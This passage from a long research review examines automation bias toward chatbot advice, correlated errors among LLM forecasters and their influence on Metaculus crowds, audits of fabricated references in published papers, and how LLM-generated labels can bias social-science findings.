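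Marcoccia and colleagues try to rule out reasonable trust by using a model that was almost always wrong on their questions. But trust can be reasonable even when the model is wrong, and participants had no obvious way of knowing that this one was so bad at film details. Three stronger models often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly, so someone used to a better chatbot could reasonably have trusted this one. People also asked for less advice when money was at stake, which is more telling. If they had fully believed the advice, a possible penalty should not have made them avoid it, so some of them probably had doubts that they ignored when a wrong answer carried no penalty.

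Planted errors also differ from natural ones in ways that could bias the results in either direction. They are usually more common, which gives attentive people more chances to become suspicious, so people may be more likely to accept rare natural errors. But experimenters also choose errors that are likely to fool people, as when Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the wrong answer that the puzzles tempt people to give. A real chatbot's mistakes may be easier to notice, or harder if they are in the middle of a long and otherwise accurate summary. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports Shaw's point that people question advice when a human adviser hesitates, while an AI system shows few signs of doubt.

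An experiment could separate sensible trust from automation bias by telling people the true error rate and varying it between groups, for example at 5%, 20% and 50%. As the rate rose, people who trust sensibly would accept fewer answers, while people with automation bias would accept nearly as many. Participants could also be allowed to look up the source, which would take a known amount of time, to show whether they check when it is worth the time. If they first answered the same questions alone, the researchers could count how many correct judgments they gave up. The main obstacle is that at an error rate of 5%, each person would have to read about 200 answers to see ten false ones, whereas the physicians in Pakistan saw three in six cases.

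## Records of forecasting platforms: do models err together, and do crowds follow them?

Experiments show that individuals adopt a model's errors. These errors will push a crowd of forecasters in the same direction only if many of them follow models outside the laboratory and those models make similar errors. Forecasting platforms keep dated forecasts and outcomes for thousands of questions, so researchers can check both conditions. Theodor Spiro did this with Metaculus data in the three studies of *The Oracle's Fingerprint*.

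### Three models and 568 questions

For the first study, Spiro took 568 yes-or-no questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025 and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a probability on each. The error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77.

By the effective-number formula, three models with a correlation of 0.77 count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.18 independent ones. Averaging them would reduce the typical error by only about 8%. Spiro gives about 1.3, which is the formula's limit as the number of models grows (1 / 0.77), and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

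This conclusion goes too far, because both errors in each pair contain the same outcome. If p₁ and p₂ are two forecasts and o is the outcome, the covariance of the errors is:

Cov(p₁ − o, p₂ − o) = Cov(p₁, p₂) − Cov(p₁, o) − Cov(p₂, o) + Var(o)

Suppose two people know nothing about a set of questions, half of which resolve yes. Each writes down random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, so the first three terms are zero, but the last is 0.25. Each person's error has a variance of 0.25 + 0.01, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25 / 0.26, or 0.96, even though neither copied the other and they have no bias in common.

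The same thing happens with better forecasters. Suppose two are equally accurate and well calibrated, meaning that events they call 30% likely happen 30% of the time, and their forecasts are related only because both track the outcome. The correlation of their errors is their Brier score divided by Var(o). Spiro's models had an average Brier score of 0.175, which gives a correlation of 0.70 if half of the questions resolved yes, and a higher correlation for any other share. The models were not well calibrated, so this is only a rough benchmark, but it means most of the 0.77 correlation could arise without any shared bias.

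The objection does not change the finding that averaging these three models would have helped little, wherever the correlation comes from. But the formula would also count three perfect forecasters who all reported the true probability as one, so it can't distinguish a shared mistake from shared knowledge or shared ignorance. Spiro's comparison with people, whose errors usually have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, relies on an earlier study of human crowds, not on these questions. Calculating the correlations separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no would remove the effect of the shared outcome.

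All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared error. Constant errors like these don't affect a correlation. Averaging the three models' forecasts would still give estimates 11 points too high on average.

### Shared errors in other tests

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of the shared outcome, because two models that are both wrong can still choose different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

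In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the answers right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. Some of the agreement on wrong answers may come from options that would also tempt people, and the questions test knowledge rather than forecasting.

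For forecasts, researchers have mostly measured how similar the models' probabilities are. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions from mid-2025, while Grok 4 differed more. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy among the five models tested, but leaving it out of the best combination of five forecasts lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The researchers chose the best combination and scored it on the same questions, and they reported no confidence intervals, so they treat these effect sizes as approximate.

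Adding copies of the same model improves a forecast little. In the simulated markets of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Combining different models also fails to improve forecasts fairly often. Csaszar and colleagues averaged the rankings from each pair of forecasters in their Kickstarter study. Only one pair's average beat the better forecaster in the pair, and chance could explain the margin.

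### When models may already know the outcome

Many forecasting results, including Spiro's, come from retrospective tests, in which the outcome may already be in a model's training data. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by recording seven models' forecasts of all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before kickoff. Douven compared 15 models on 208 questions from Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money. Models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions that had resolved before their training data ended than on later ones. On the full set, the average forecast of five small models had a Brier score 36% worse than that of ten large commercial models. On the 94 questions that had resolved after all the models' training data ended, it was 9% worse.

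Search tools can also leak outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, restricted a web search for "jan 6" to pages from before 2020. The results were still mostly about US politics, even though the date became strongly associated with politics only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol. They also found that 3.8% of the questions in one retrospective test, and 10% in another, could be answered without forecasting, because those questions could be in the test only if they had resolved in a particular way.

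Training data can distort correlations in either direction. Two models that remember the same outcomes will do well on the same questions, which makes their errors look more alike. If they remember different outcomes, their errors look less alike. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compared older and newer questions from Polymarket, using the correlation between models' squared errors:

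| Pair of models | Questions resolved by the end of 2024 | Questions resolved from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Two Qwen models | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| One of each | 0.32 | 0.53 |

The Claude models' training data cover the older questions. According to Li and colleagues, the two Qwen models' training data end before either set begins, and the correlation between their errors barely changed from one set to the other. This suggests that memory of the outcomes had hidden some of the similarity between the Claude models' errors. The newer set is not entirely free of this problem, because it begins on 30 June 2025 and three of the four Claude models have training data that end after that date. Squared errors can also be correlated because they depend on the same outcome. Two forecasters who always answer about 30% will both have small errors when the answer is no and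 large ones when it is yes. Li and colleagues suggest that the models hedge towards similar base rates when they do not know the outcome.

Spiro tried to remove leaked questions by dropping the 154 that all three models got right with more than 95% confidence. The mean correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78. But this rule keeps questions whose answers only one or two of the models had memorized, and it removes easy questions that the models may have forecast without having seen the answers.

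### Did the crowd move towards the models?

Spiro's second study used 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each one, it compared the last crowd forecast before November 2022 with the first one from February 2023 onwards. The crowd had moved towards the answers that the three models later gave (r = 0.20), but it had also moved towards the truth. A regression separated the two:

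change in crowd forecast = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − old forecast) + 0.023 × (models' answer − old forecast)

The last coefficient can be read like a weight on advice. With the outcome held constant, the crowd moved 2.3% of the way towards the models. The 95% interval runs from −2.7% to 7.3%, so the movement could be zero. If the true figure were 2.3%, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time.

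The result rules out the possibility that every forecaster gave the models a weight of 0.4, as people often do with advice in experiments, because the coefficient would then have been far above 0.073. If one forecaster in ten had done so, it would have been about 0.04, well within the interval. Metaculus also uses a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so a small minority of forecasters may hardly move it.

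The raw correlation of 0.20 has a flaw much like the one in the first study, because the old forecast appears in both quantities. If the old forecast was too high by chance, the crowd would probably lower it later and the models' answer would probably be below it. The two quantities would then be correlated even if nobody had consulted a model. Repeating the calculation for a three-month period before ChatGPT existed would show how much correlation to expect without it.

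The timing is a bigger problem. February 2023 was only two months after ChatGPT's launch, before heavy use of chatbots, and the models in Spiro's study did not exist yet, so forecasters could not have consulted them. If the ChatGPT of early 2023 gave different answers, the study could have missed its influence. The later models may also have been trained on the outcomes, which makes it hard to tell whether forecasts matched their answers because of a model's influence or because the forecasters were right.

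Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to follow a model at the time. On the 568 questions, the crowd had a Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of Spiro's models. The best bots now nearly match professional forecasters, so the weak influence of models on the crowd in early 2023 is a poor guide to their influence in 2026.

### Five topics before and after ChatGPT

In the third study, Spiro calculated how much the models and the crowd overestimated the chance of a yes outcome in each of five topics. If people were copying models, the crowd's pattern of bias should have become more like the models' after ChatGPT's launch. The biases below are in percentage points.

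| Topic | Questions before / after | Models' bias | Crowd's bias before | Crowd's bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

The correlation between the two patterns fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT to −0.28 after it. Spiro infers that the models had learned existing human biases from their training data and that Metaculus forecasters did not then absorb them from the models. That is plausible, but each correlation has only five data points, and chance could easily explain the change (p = 0.92). Most of the reversal also depends on eight technology questions. Without technology, the correlation would have fallen only from 0.55 to 0.41.

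The early resemblance may also arise partly because the models and the crowd were scored on many of the same outcomes. The models' bias seems to be measured across both periods, and about three-quarters of the questions come from the earlier one. If unusually many early technology questions happened to resolve no, both the models and the early crowd would look too optimistic about technology.

### Models that read market prices

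Crowds can also influence models. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger run ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test of forecasting models. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), they report that several models copied market prices when the prompt included them. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

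*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed ForecastBench's records up to August 2026. On an index where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own test models scored a median of 51.5 when they were not shown the market price and 68.1 when they were. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The forecasts of 77 entries correlated with the market price at above 0.95.

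A close match does not prove copying, as Dominus points out, because a good independent forecaster would often agree with a good market. The superforecasters in ForecastBench saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. There is also evidence that models can add information that market prices don't already contain. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) was slightly less accurate than the market on one set of questions, but a combination of its forecasts and the market's was more accurate than the market alone.

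A model may also have access to a market price that isn't in its prompt. Paleka and colleagues note that human forecasts can be in a model's training data or search results, which makes comparing the model with the market circular. Metaculus avoids part of this problem in its contests by hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

People complete the feedback loop when they consult the model and then bet or forecast. Suppose the ministry analyst's own estimate is 15%, a market gives 35%, and a chatbot that has read the market also gives 35%. Averaging the analyst's estimate with the market's gives 25%, but averaging all three gives 28% because it counts the market twice. If the analyst then places a bet, the market's price will partly reflect its own earlier value, and the next model to read it will use it as if it were new information.

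No one seems to have measured this second half of the circle since Spiro's attempt. In July 2026, Good Judgment said that no one had explored whether the best systems forecast independently or repackage market prices. Xu and colleagues list a related feedback, between published forecasts and the events they predict, as an open problem.

Models could also affect the recorded outcomes used to score forecasts. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested how well three models judged the way market questions should resolve. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but the actual vote was less accurate because the models often failed on the same questions. If a market used such a vote, it could record a wrong outcome, and a forecasting model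 that had made the same mistake would get a good score.

### What platform records can add to experiments

Experiments can show that a model's answer changed someone's forecast, because the researchers decide who sees it. But experiments usually last an hour or two and often involve people with little experience of forecasting. Platform records cover years of voluntary use by skilled forecasters with reputations or money at stake. They also include the crowd's forecast, so researchers can see whether individual errors cancel out. But the records usually don't show which forecasters consulted a model or what answers they got.

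A platform could fill part of this gap by saving popular chatbots' answers to its open questions every day. When a company replaces one model with another, some answers will change even though nothing has happened in the world. If the crowd then moved towards the new answers on those questions but did not move on others, the models would be the likely cause. Spiro estimates that about 500 questions would be enough for such a study to detect an effect of 0.023 reliably, but judging by the standard error in the second study, it would take about 1,300.

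## Audits of published papers: fabricated references that passed review

Published papers, like forecasting records, rarely show whether the author consulted a language model. But a reference list can contain evidence of it, because models invent plausible works, which someone copying from a real article would not do. References are easier to check than most claims because software can search databases of published work for millions of titles to see whether the cited articles exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, and they note that no comparable index exists for a factual claim in a policy memo.

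### Biomedical papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for a 2026 letter to *The Lancet*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023. In 2025 it was one in 458, and over the first seven weeks of 2026 it reached one in 277. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, describe the main steps:

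1. Software extracted 125.6 million references and kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed number or a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication.
2. It looked up each identifier and compared the record with the reference.
3. If they did not match, it searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.
4. A language model helped to screen out harmless differences, such as shortened titles, and the researchers validated results by hand.

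A reference counted as fabricated if its title was in none of the databases. The team found 4,046 of them in 2,810 papers.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) puts the system's precision at 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 flagged references may be real works. Spread evenly over all the papers, that would be about 1.5 false alarms per 10,000. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* reports about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. False alarms could explain over a third of the 2023 figure but hardly any of the 2026 figure, so the true increase may be steeper than the reported one. The audit also skipped 28.5 million references without an identifier. Many fabrications were presumably among them, because an invented article has no identifier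 of its own.

### Computational linguistics conferences

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, audited all 17,842 papers from six conferences in the ACL (Association for Computational Linguistics) family held in 2024 and 2025. Software extracted about 742,000 references from the PDFs, and the researchers kept those that mentioned an ACL conference or arXiv, a site where authors post papers before peer review. They searched four databases for each title and flagged the reference if no listed title was at least 90% similar, character by character. This flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers, which the researchers then checked by hand, stopping at the first fabrication in each paper.

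A reference counted as fabricated if no such work could be found, or if the closest real work differed in at least two key details, such as the title, authors, venue or page numbers. By this definition, 295 papers had at least one fabricated reference: 20 in 2024 (0.28%) and 275 in 2025 (2.59%).

Nine out of ten flagged papers were therefore false alarms, often because the software had misread the PDF. Such errors rarely occur several times in one paper, so multiple flags were stronger evidence of fabrication. Only 5% of papers with one flagged reference had a fabrication, compared with 61% of those with four. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found the same problem in surveys of AI research, where 78.5% of 939 apparently nonexistent references were parsing errors and only 5.1% seemed to cite works that don't exist.

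Checking by hand removes most of these mistakes, but the two-detail rule can still count a real work that someone cited carelessly. However, the audit left out most references to journals, books and other conferences, so Sakai and colleagues treat 295 as a minimum.

### Machine-learning and security conferences

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) used a program called RefChecker to check the references in accepted papers from three machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and one computer security conference (USENIX Security). RefChecker looks up each reference in several databases, then searches the web for any it cannot resolve. The researchers counted a reference as a likely fabrication if the work did not exist or its author list was substantially wrong. They did not count wrong years, wrong venues or small variations in names. In 2025, about one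 in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers had at least two likely fabrications.

False alarms are a concern here too. When Badalova and Mayr tried RefChecker on 104 references, it caught 32 of the 33 problematic ones but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. The audit must have flagged good references far less often, because Russinovich and colleagues report that usually fewer than 1% of references failed. But even if the program wrongly failed only 0.5% of good references at random, about 2.6% of papers with 50 good references would have two or more failures.

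### Why the rates differ

GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-generated text and false references, audited largely the same NeurIPS papers as Russinovich and colleagues. It checked 4,841 papers from the 2025 conference and reported 100 fabricated references in 53 of them, or 1.1%. Its staff reviewed every flagged reference by hand. Even if all 53 papers had two or more fabricated references, that rate would be less than a quarter of the one Russinovich and colleagues report. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) audited papers from eight AI and security conferences and also checked flagged references by hand. Of the 2,530 references that their software flagged, 1,301 were real academic works, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid.

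| Audit | What counted | Share of 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues, biomedicine | Title in no database, among references with an identifier | 0.22% |
| GPTZero, NeurIPS | Work not found, or only a partial match | 1.1% |
| *GhostCite*, eight AI and security conferences | Work not found, or a real work with a wrong title or other details | 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues, ACL conferences | Work not found, or at least two details wrong | 2.6% |
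| Russinovich and colleagues, NeurIPS and USENIX Security | At least two references with no such work or the wrong authors | about 5% |

Fields also differ in how much their authors use language models, but method seems to affect the estimates more. Zhao and colleagues counted references whose titles they could not find, then subtracted the rate from before ChatGPT to account for ordinary errors and gaps in the databases. They estimate 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in the same archive for a period of just over three years. Zhao's team included references without identifiers, which probably explains part of the difference. Their estimate would also rise if authors had begun to cite more real works missing from the databases.

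The differences between fields are smaller when researchers use the same method for all of them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were fabricated by August 2025, compared with 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint site for social science and law.

The upward trend is more certain than any of these levels, because audits with different definitions all found it. *GhostCite* found that 0.76% to 0.98% of papers already had an invalid reference in each year from 2020 to 2024, before the share rose to 1.61% in 2025.

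### What the false references look like

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted GPTZero's 100 NeurIPS references by their most obvious fault:

| Main fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Everything invented | 66 | An article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" in a real engineering journal |
| Real and false details mixed | 27 | The real authors of a 2020 paper, with the wrong title, volume and page numbers |
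| Identifier of another work | 4 | A working arXiv number that leads to an unrelated paper |
| Unfilled template | 2 | An author named "Firstname Lastname" |
| Plausible title that does not exist | 1 | An article on interpretability by "Nanda, N.", perhaps a real researcher in that field |

Ansari also reports that every reference combined two kinds of fault, but the coding scheme made this almost certain by giving each reference a main and a secondary category. In another 29 references, the secondary fault was an identifier that belonged to a different work. A reviewer who clicked on one of these 33 links would have reached a real paper and might have stopped checking. Familiar names and suitable technical vocabulary made other references look right.

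These features explain how a false reference could pass a quick check, but many reviewers probably didn't check at all. A reference containing the name "Firstname Lastname" passed review at a conference that had told its reviewers to flag hallucinations. In the *GhostCite* survey, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Thorough checking is also slow. The 16-person *GhostCite* team took about a month to check 2,530 references. Of the 53 affected NeurIPS papers, 49 had only one or two false references, so checking a few references at random would usually have missed them.

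Journals do not reliably remove false references either. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references and were later published in journals, and they estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained after publication. But this sample includes only preprints that journals accepted. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (2026) that one company's checker flags about ten times as many references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers stop many of the worst manuscripts.

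### Whether the errors travel

Some nonexistent works are cited in several papers. Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar listed a 2024 ACL paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" that the conference never published. At least two later papers cite it. Ansari traced one of the false NeurIPS references to the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari thinks a language model learned the reference from that preprint, but the NeurIPS authors could also have copied it themselves.

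Models can invent the same work more than once, so a repeated title doesn't prove copying. Ben Williamson, an education researcher and journal editor, received a manuscript that cited "Education governance and datafication", a paper of his that does not exist. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) quotes his account of searching for it and finding the same title with different authors and a different journal. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study of this reference, which concludes that models predictably recombine real names, journals and keywords. Two authors who have never read each other's work could therefore also share an error by getting the same false reference from separate chats.

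People also spread false references without language models. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) counted 19 journal articles from 2018 and 2019 that cited the same nonexistent work. Three of the 11 that its author could read listed the work in their references but didn't mention it in the text. *GhostCite* found 16 papers that gave the same wrong title for a real paper, apparently because a conference website's "cite" button supplied it.

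In the *GhostCite* data, the ten most repeated false titles together appeared 48 times, about 6% of the 739 invalid references. This count covers only eight conferences and includes wrong titles for real works, so it does not measure how often people copy fabricated references. No study seems to have sampled fabricated references and counted how many later papers cite each one.

Zhao and colleagues found that a growing share of references match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them, which makes the fabrications harder to detect. According to their supplement, they accepted a work as real if Google Scholar listed it with at least three citations, even if they could not find the work itself. Their count would therefore miss a fabricated reference that had reached three citations there.

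### Whether a false reference matters

*NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a statement from the NeurIPS board that wrong references do "not necessarily" invalidate a paper's content. Authors might, for example, have given a model a partial description of a work and asked it for a formatted reference. That could explain many of the 27 references that mix real and false details, but is less likely to explain the 66 with nothing real in them.

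Naddaf and Quill describe a case that fits the board's view. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a garbled reference to one of his preprints in a dental journal paper. A co-author of the paper said that a language model had suggested the reference and that the error did not affect the conclusions. The journal corrected the reference to cite the real preprint. By contrast, Topaz's team found a paper in which 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated.

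Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. According to Retraction Watch, Topaz would retract only papers whose conclusions depend on the false references, and prefers a correction when one or two are incidental. About 91% of the affected papers in his audit had only one or two false references, though even one can support a central claim. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers.

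An audit of reference lists cannot show how often a false reference changed a paper's conclusion. To find out, specialists would have to identify the claim each reference supports, look for other evidence for that claim and judge whether the paper's result depends on it. The audits also cannot show who or what invented a reference. Some may come from paper mills, which sell authorship of fabricated papers, or from deliberate fraud that didn't involve a language model.

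These audits also don't count real works that authors misdescribe. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common than nonexistent titles and harder to detect. If the ministry analyst had cited a real article on local truces to support the 30% base rate for national agreements, the reference would have passed all the audits' checks.

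## Reanalyses of research data labelled by models

A model's errors can also be in a paper's data, where they are harder to spot than a false reference. For example, a researcher might have a language model label 20,000 news reports for ceasefire violations, and then use the labels in a regression to estimate how violations vary with other factors, or in a chart of violations per month. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on this practice. Of the 85 that recommended it, 48 did not address how to validate the model's labels.

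### How labelling errors distort a comparison

Suppose half of the 20,000 reports are about government forces and half are about rebels. The researcher compares the share of reports in each half that describe violations. In every row of this invented example, the model correctly labels 90% of the reports about each side.

| Model's errors | True shares (government, rebels) | Shares in the model's labels | True difference | Measured difference |
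|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40%, 20% | 42%, 26% | 20 points | 16 points |
| False alarms for the government, misses for the rebels | 30%, 30% | 40%, 20% | 0 points | 20 points |
| Misses for the government, false alarms for the rebels | 35%, 25% | 25%, 35% | 10 points | −10 points |

Random errors shrink the measured difference between the two sides, while errors that depend on the side can create a difference or reverse it. Accuracy measures only how many errors there are. At 90% accuracy on each side, errors can move each side's share by up to ten points in either direction, and the difference between the sides by up to twenty.

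A large collection makes this worse, because even a small bias becomes statistically significant. If the model were 99% accurate but all its errors favoured the rebels, it could turn two equal shares of 30% into 31% and 29%. With 10,000 reports per side, that difference has a p-value of about 0.002. If a company updates its model halfway through the project, a change in the model's errors can also look like a change in the war.

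*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) used 10,000 simulated patient records to show that a less accurate labeller can distort an estimate less. The true effect of a drug on side effects was 1.0. A labeller that was 85% accurate and made random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two labellers were 94% accurate. One missed side effects mostly in patients who took the drug and gave 0.37, while the other missed them mostly in patients who did not and gave 1.43.

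### Two published studies with new labels

Yang and Wang then had eight models relabel the texts from two published studies. The first was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils, in which human graders had scored the pupils' essays. The human scores gave an effect of 0.44. Each model's scores also showed a significant benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Random noise in the scores could explain some of the shrinkage if the effect is in standard deviations, but it doesn't explain how the models' estimates ranked, because the model with the largest estimate agreed less closely with the human graders than another model with a smaller estimate.

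The second study found that Russian state television credited officials with good economic news more often than it blamed them for bad news. The original difference, based on crowdworkers' labels, was about 0.24. Of the eight models tested, some reproduced this difference, but labels from two gave the opposite result. The crowdworkers may have made mistakes too, but at least some of the models must be wrong because their results conflict. Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120B, whose labels gave opposite results, labelled half of the news items differently.

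*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes how such reversals can happen. Some models label too leniently, which makes online content look safer than it is, and others choose neutral labels too often, which makes public opinion look more moderate than it is. A researcher who switches models during a project may therefore reverse the conclusion without changing the analysis.

### The "LLM hacking" study

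Baumann and colleagues tested the problem on a much larger scale, giving 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets to 18 models, with five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference that the human labels did not, failed to show one that the human labels did, or reversed its direction.

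| Labels from | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels, so it does not mean that 31% of published findings based on GPT-4o are wrong. Using larger models led to fewer missed and reversed differences, but it produced false ones about as often as using the smallest Llama model did.

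Errors were most common for weak effects. When the human labels gave a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05, the models' labels produced a significant difference almost 70% of the time. The error rate was lower for stronger effects but remained substantial even far from the threshold. When GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a difference, the estimate of its size was still off by 41% on average.

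High accuracy gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93% on F1, an accuracy measure that counts both misses and false alarms, but still led to wrong conclusions half the time. The researchers' analysis explained only 15% of the variation, and prompt style accounted for less than 1% of that explained portion.

These are the rates of accidental error, when a researcher picks a reasonable model and prompt without knowing the result. Someone who tries many settings and reports the most convenient one can get wrong results far more often. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. Using only the seven best models,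 a researcher could still produce a false difference for 70% of the hypotheses.

The 94% figure reflects the number of attempts more than it reflects the models. Each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations of model and prompt. If each combination had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the normal rate for a sound test, at least one would produce a false positive 99% of the time. The combinations were not independent, because they used the same texts, but the comparison shows why a result from a single reported setting is weak evidence when the researcher could have tried 90 of them.

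### Objections and newer models

In a reply to the study, *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card accepts that the choice of model can change a result but questions the error rates. Baumann and colleagues treat human labels as the truth, although a strong model may be more reliable than some crowdworkers. They also generated about half of the hypotheses, for example by splitting texts according to whether they contain a certain word. That word may influence the model's label, which would make the error rate differ between the two groups. Card adds that almost no two social groups are exactly equal, so many of the differences counted as false may be real ones that the human-labelled samples were too small to detect.

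The researchers may instead have made the error rates too low by removing texts on which the human labellers disagreed. A real project would have to keep these harder cases.

No one seems to have rerun the 37 tasks with models from 2026. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) comes closest. It tested 20 models, from GPT-5 Chat to Claude Opus 4.8, in 11 settings on two tasks where there was known to be no effect. In one task, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots. In 23 of the 197 usable combinations of model and setting, the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated. This happened in none of the 49 combinations with the five newest models, which is encouraging, but a model that always answered "human" would also get a perfect score.

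In the other task, models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect when a model chose the second day at least 53% of the time, which happened in 44 of 184 usable combinations (24%). But with 100 pairs of days, a fair coin would reach 53% about 31% of the time. Only two combinations reached 59%, the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. This is therefore weak evidence that the newer models are biased on this task.

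Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers publish their prompts and analysis plan in advance, then run the analysis on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that nobody can tune a prompt to the model. The average wait would have been about two weeks. In their tests, 73% of the false effects on the diary task disappeared with the next model, but about 76% should disappear anyway if 24% of combinations produce a false effect by chance. The proposal still makes sense as a safeguard against deliberate choice of prompts or models, but it would not remove a bias that the old and new models share.

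### Correcting the labels with a random sample

A researcher can also measure the model's errors and subtract them. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, conclude that valid estimates from model-labelled data require combining the labels with other data. In practice, this usually means that people label a random subset of the texts by hand. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this. For an average, the formula is:

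corrected average = average model label in the remaining texts + average of (human label − model label) in the hand-labelled texts

Suppose people label 500 of the 20,000 reports. The model marks 36% of the other 19,500 as violations. Among the 500, it marks 175 and people mark 145, because the model has 40 false alarms and 10 misses. The human rate minus the model's rate is (10 − 40) / 500, or −6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 30%.

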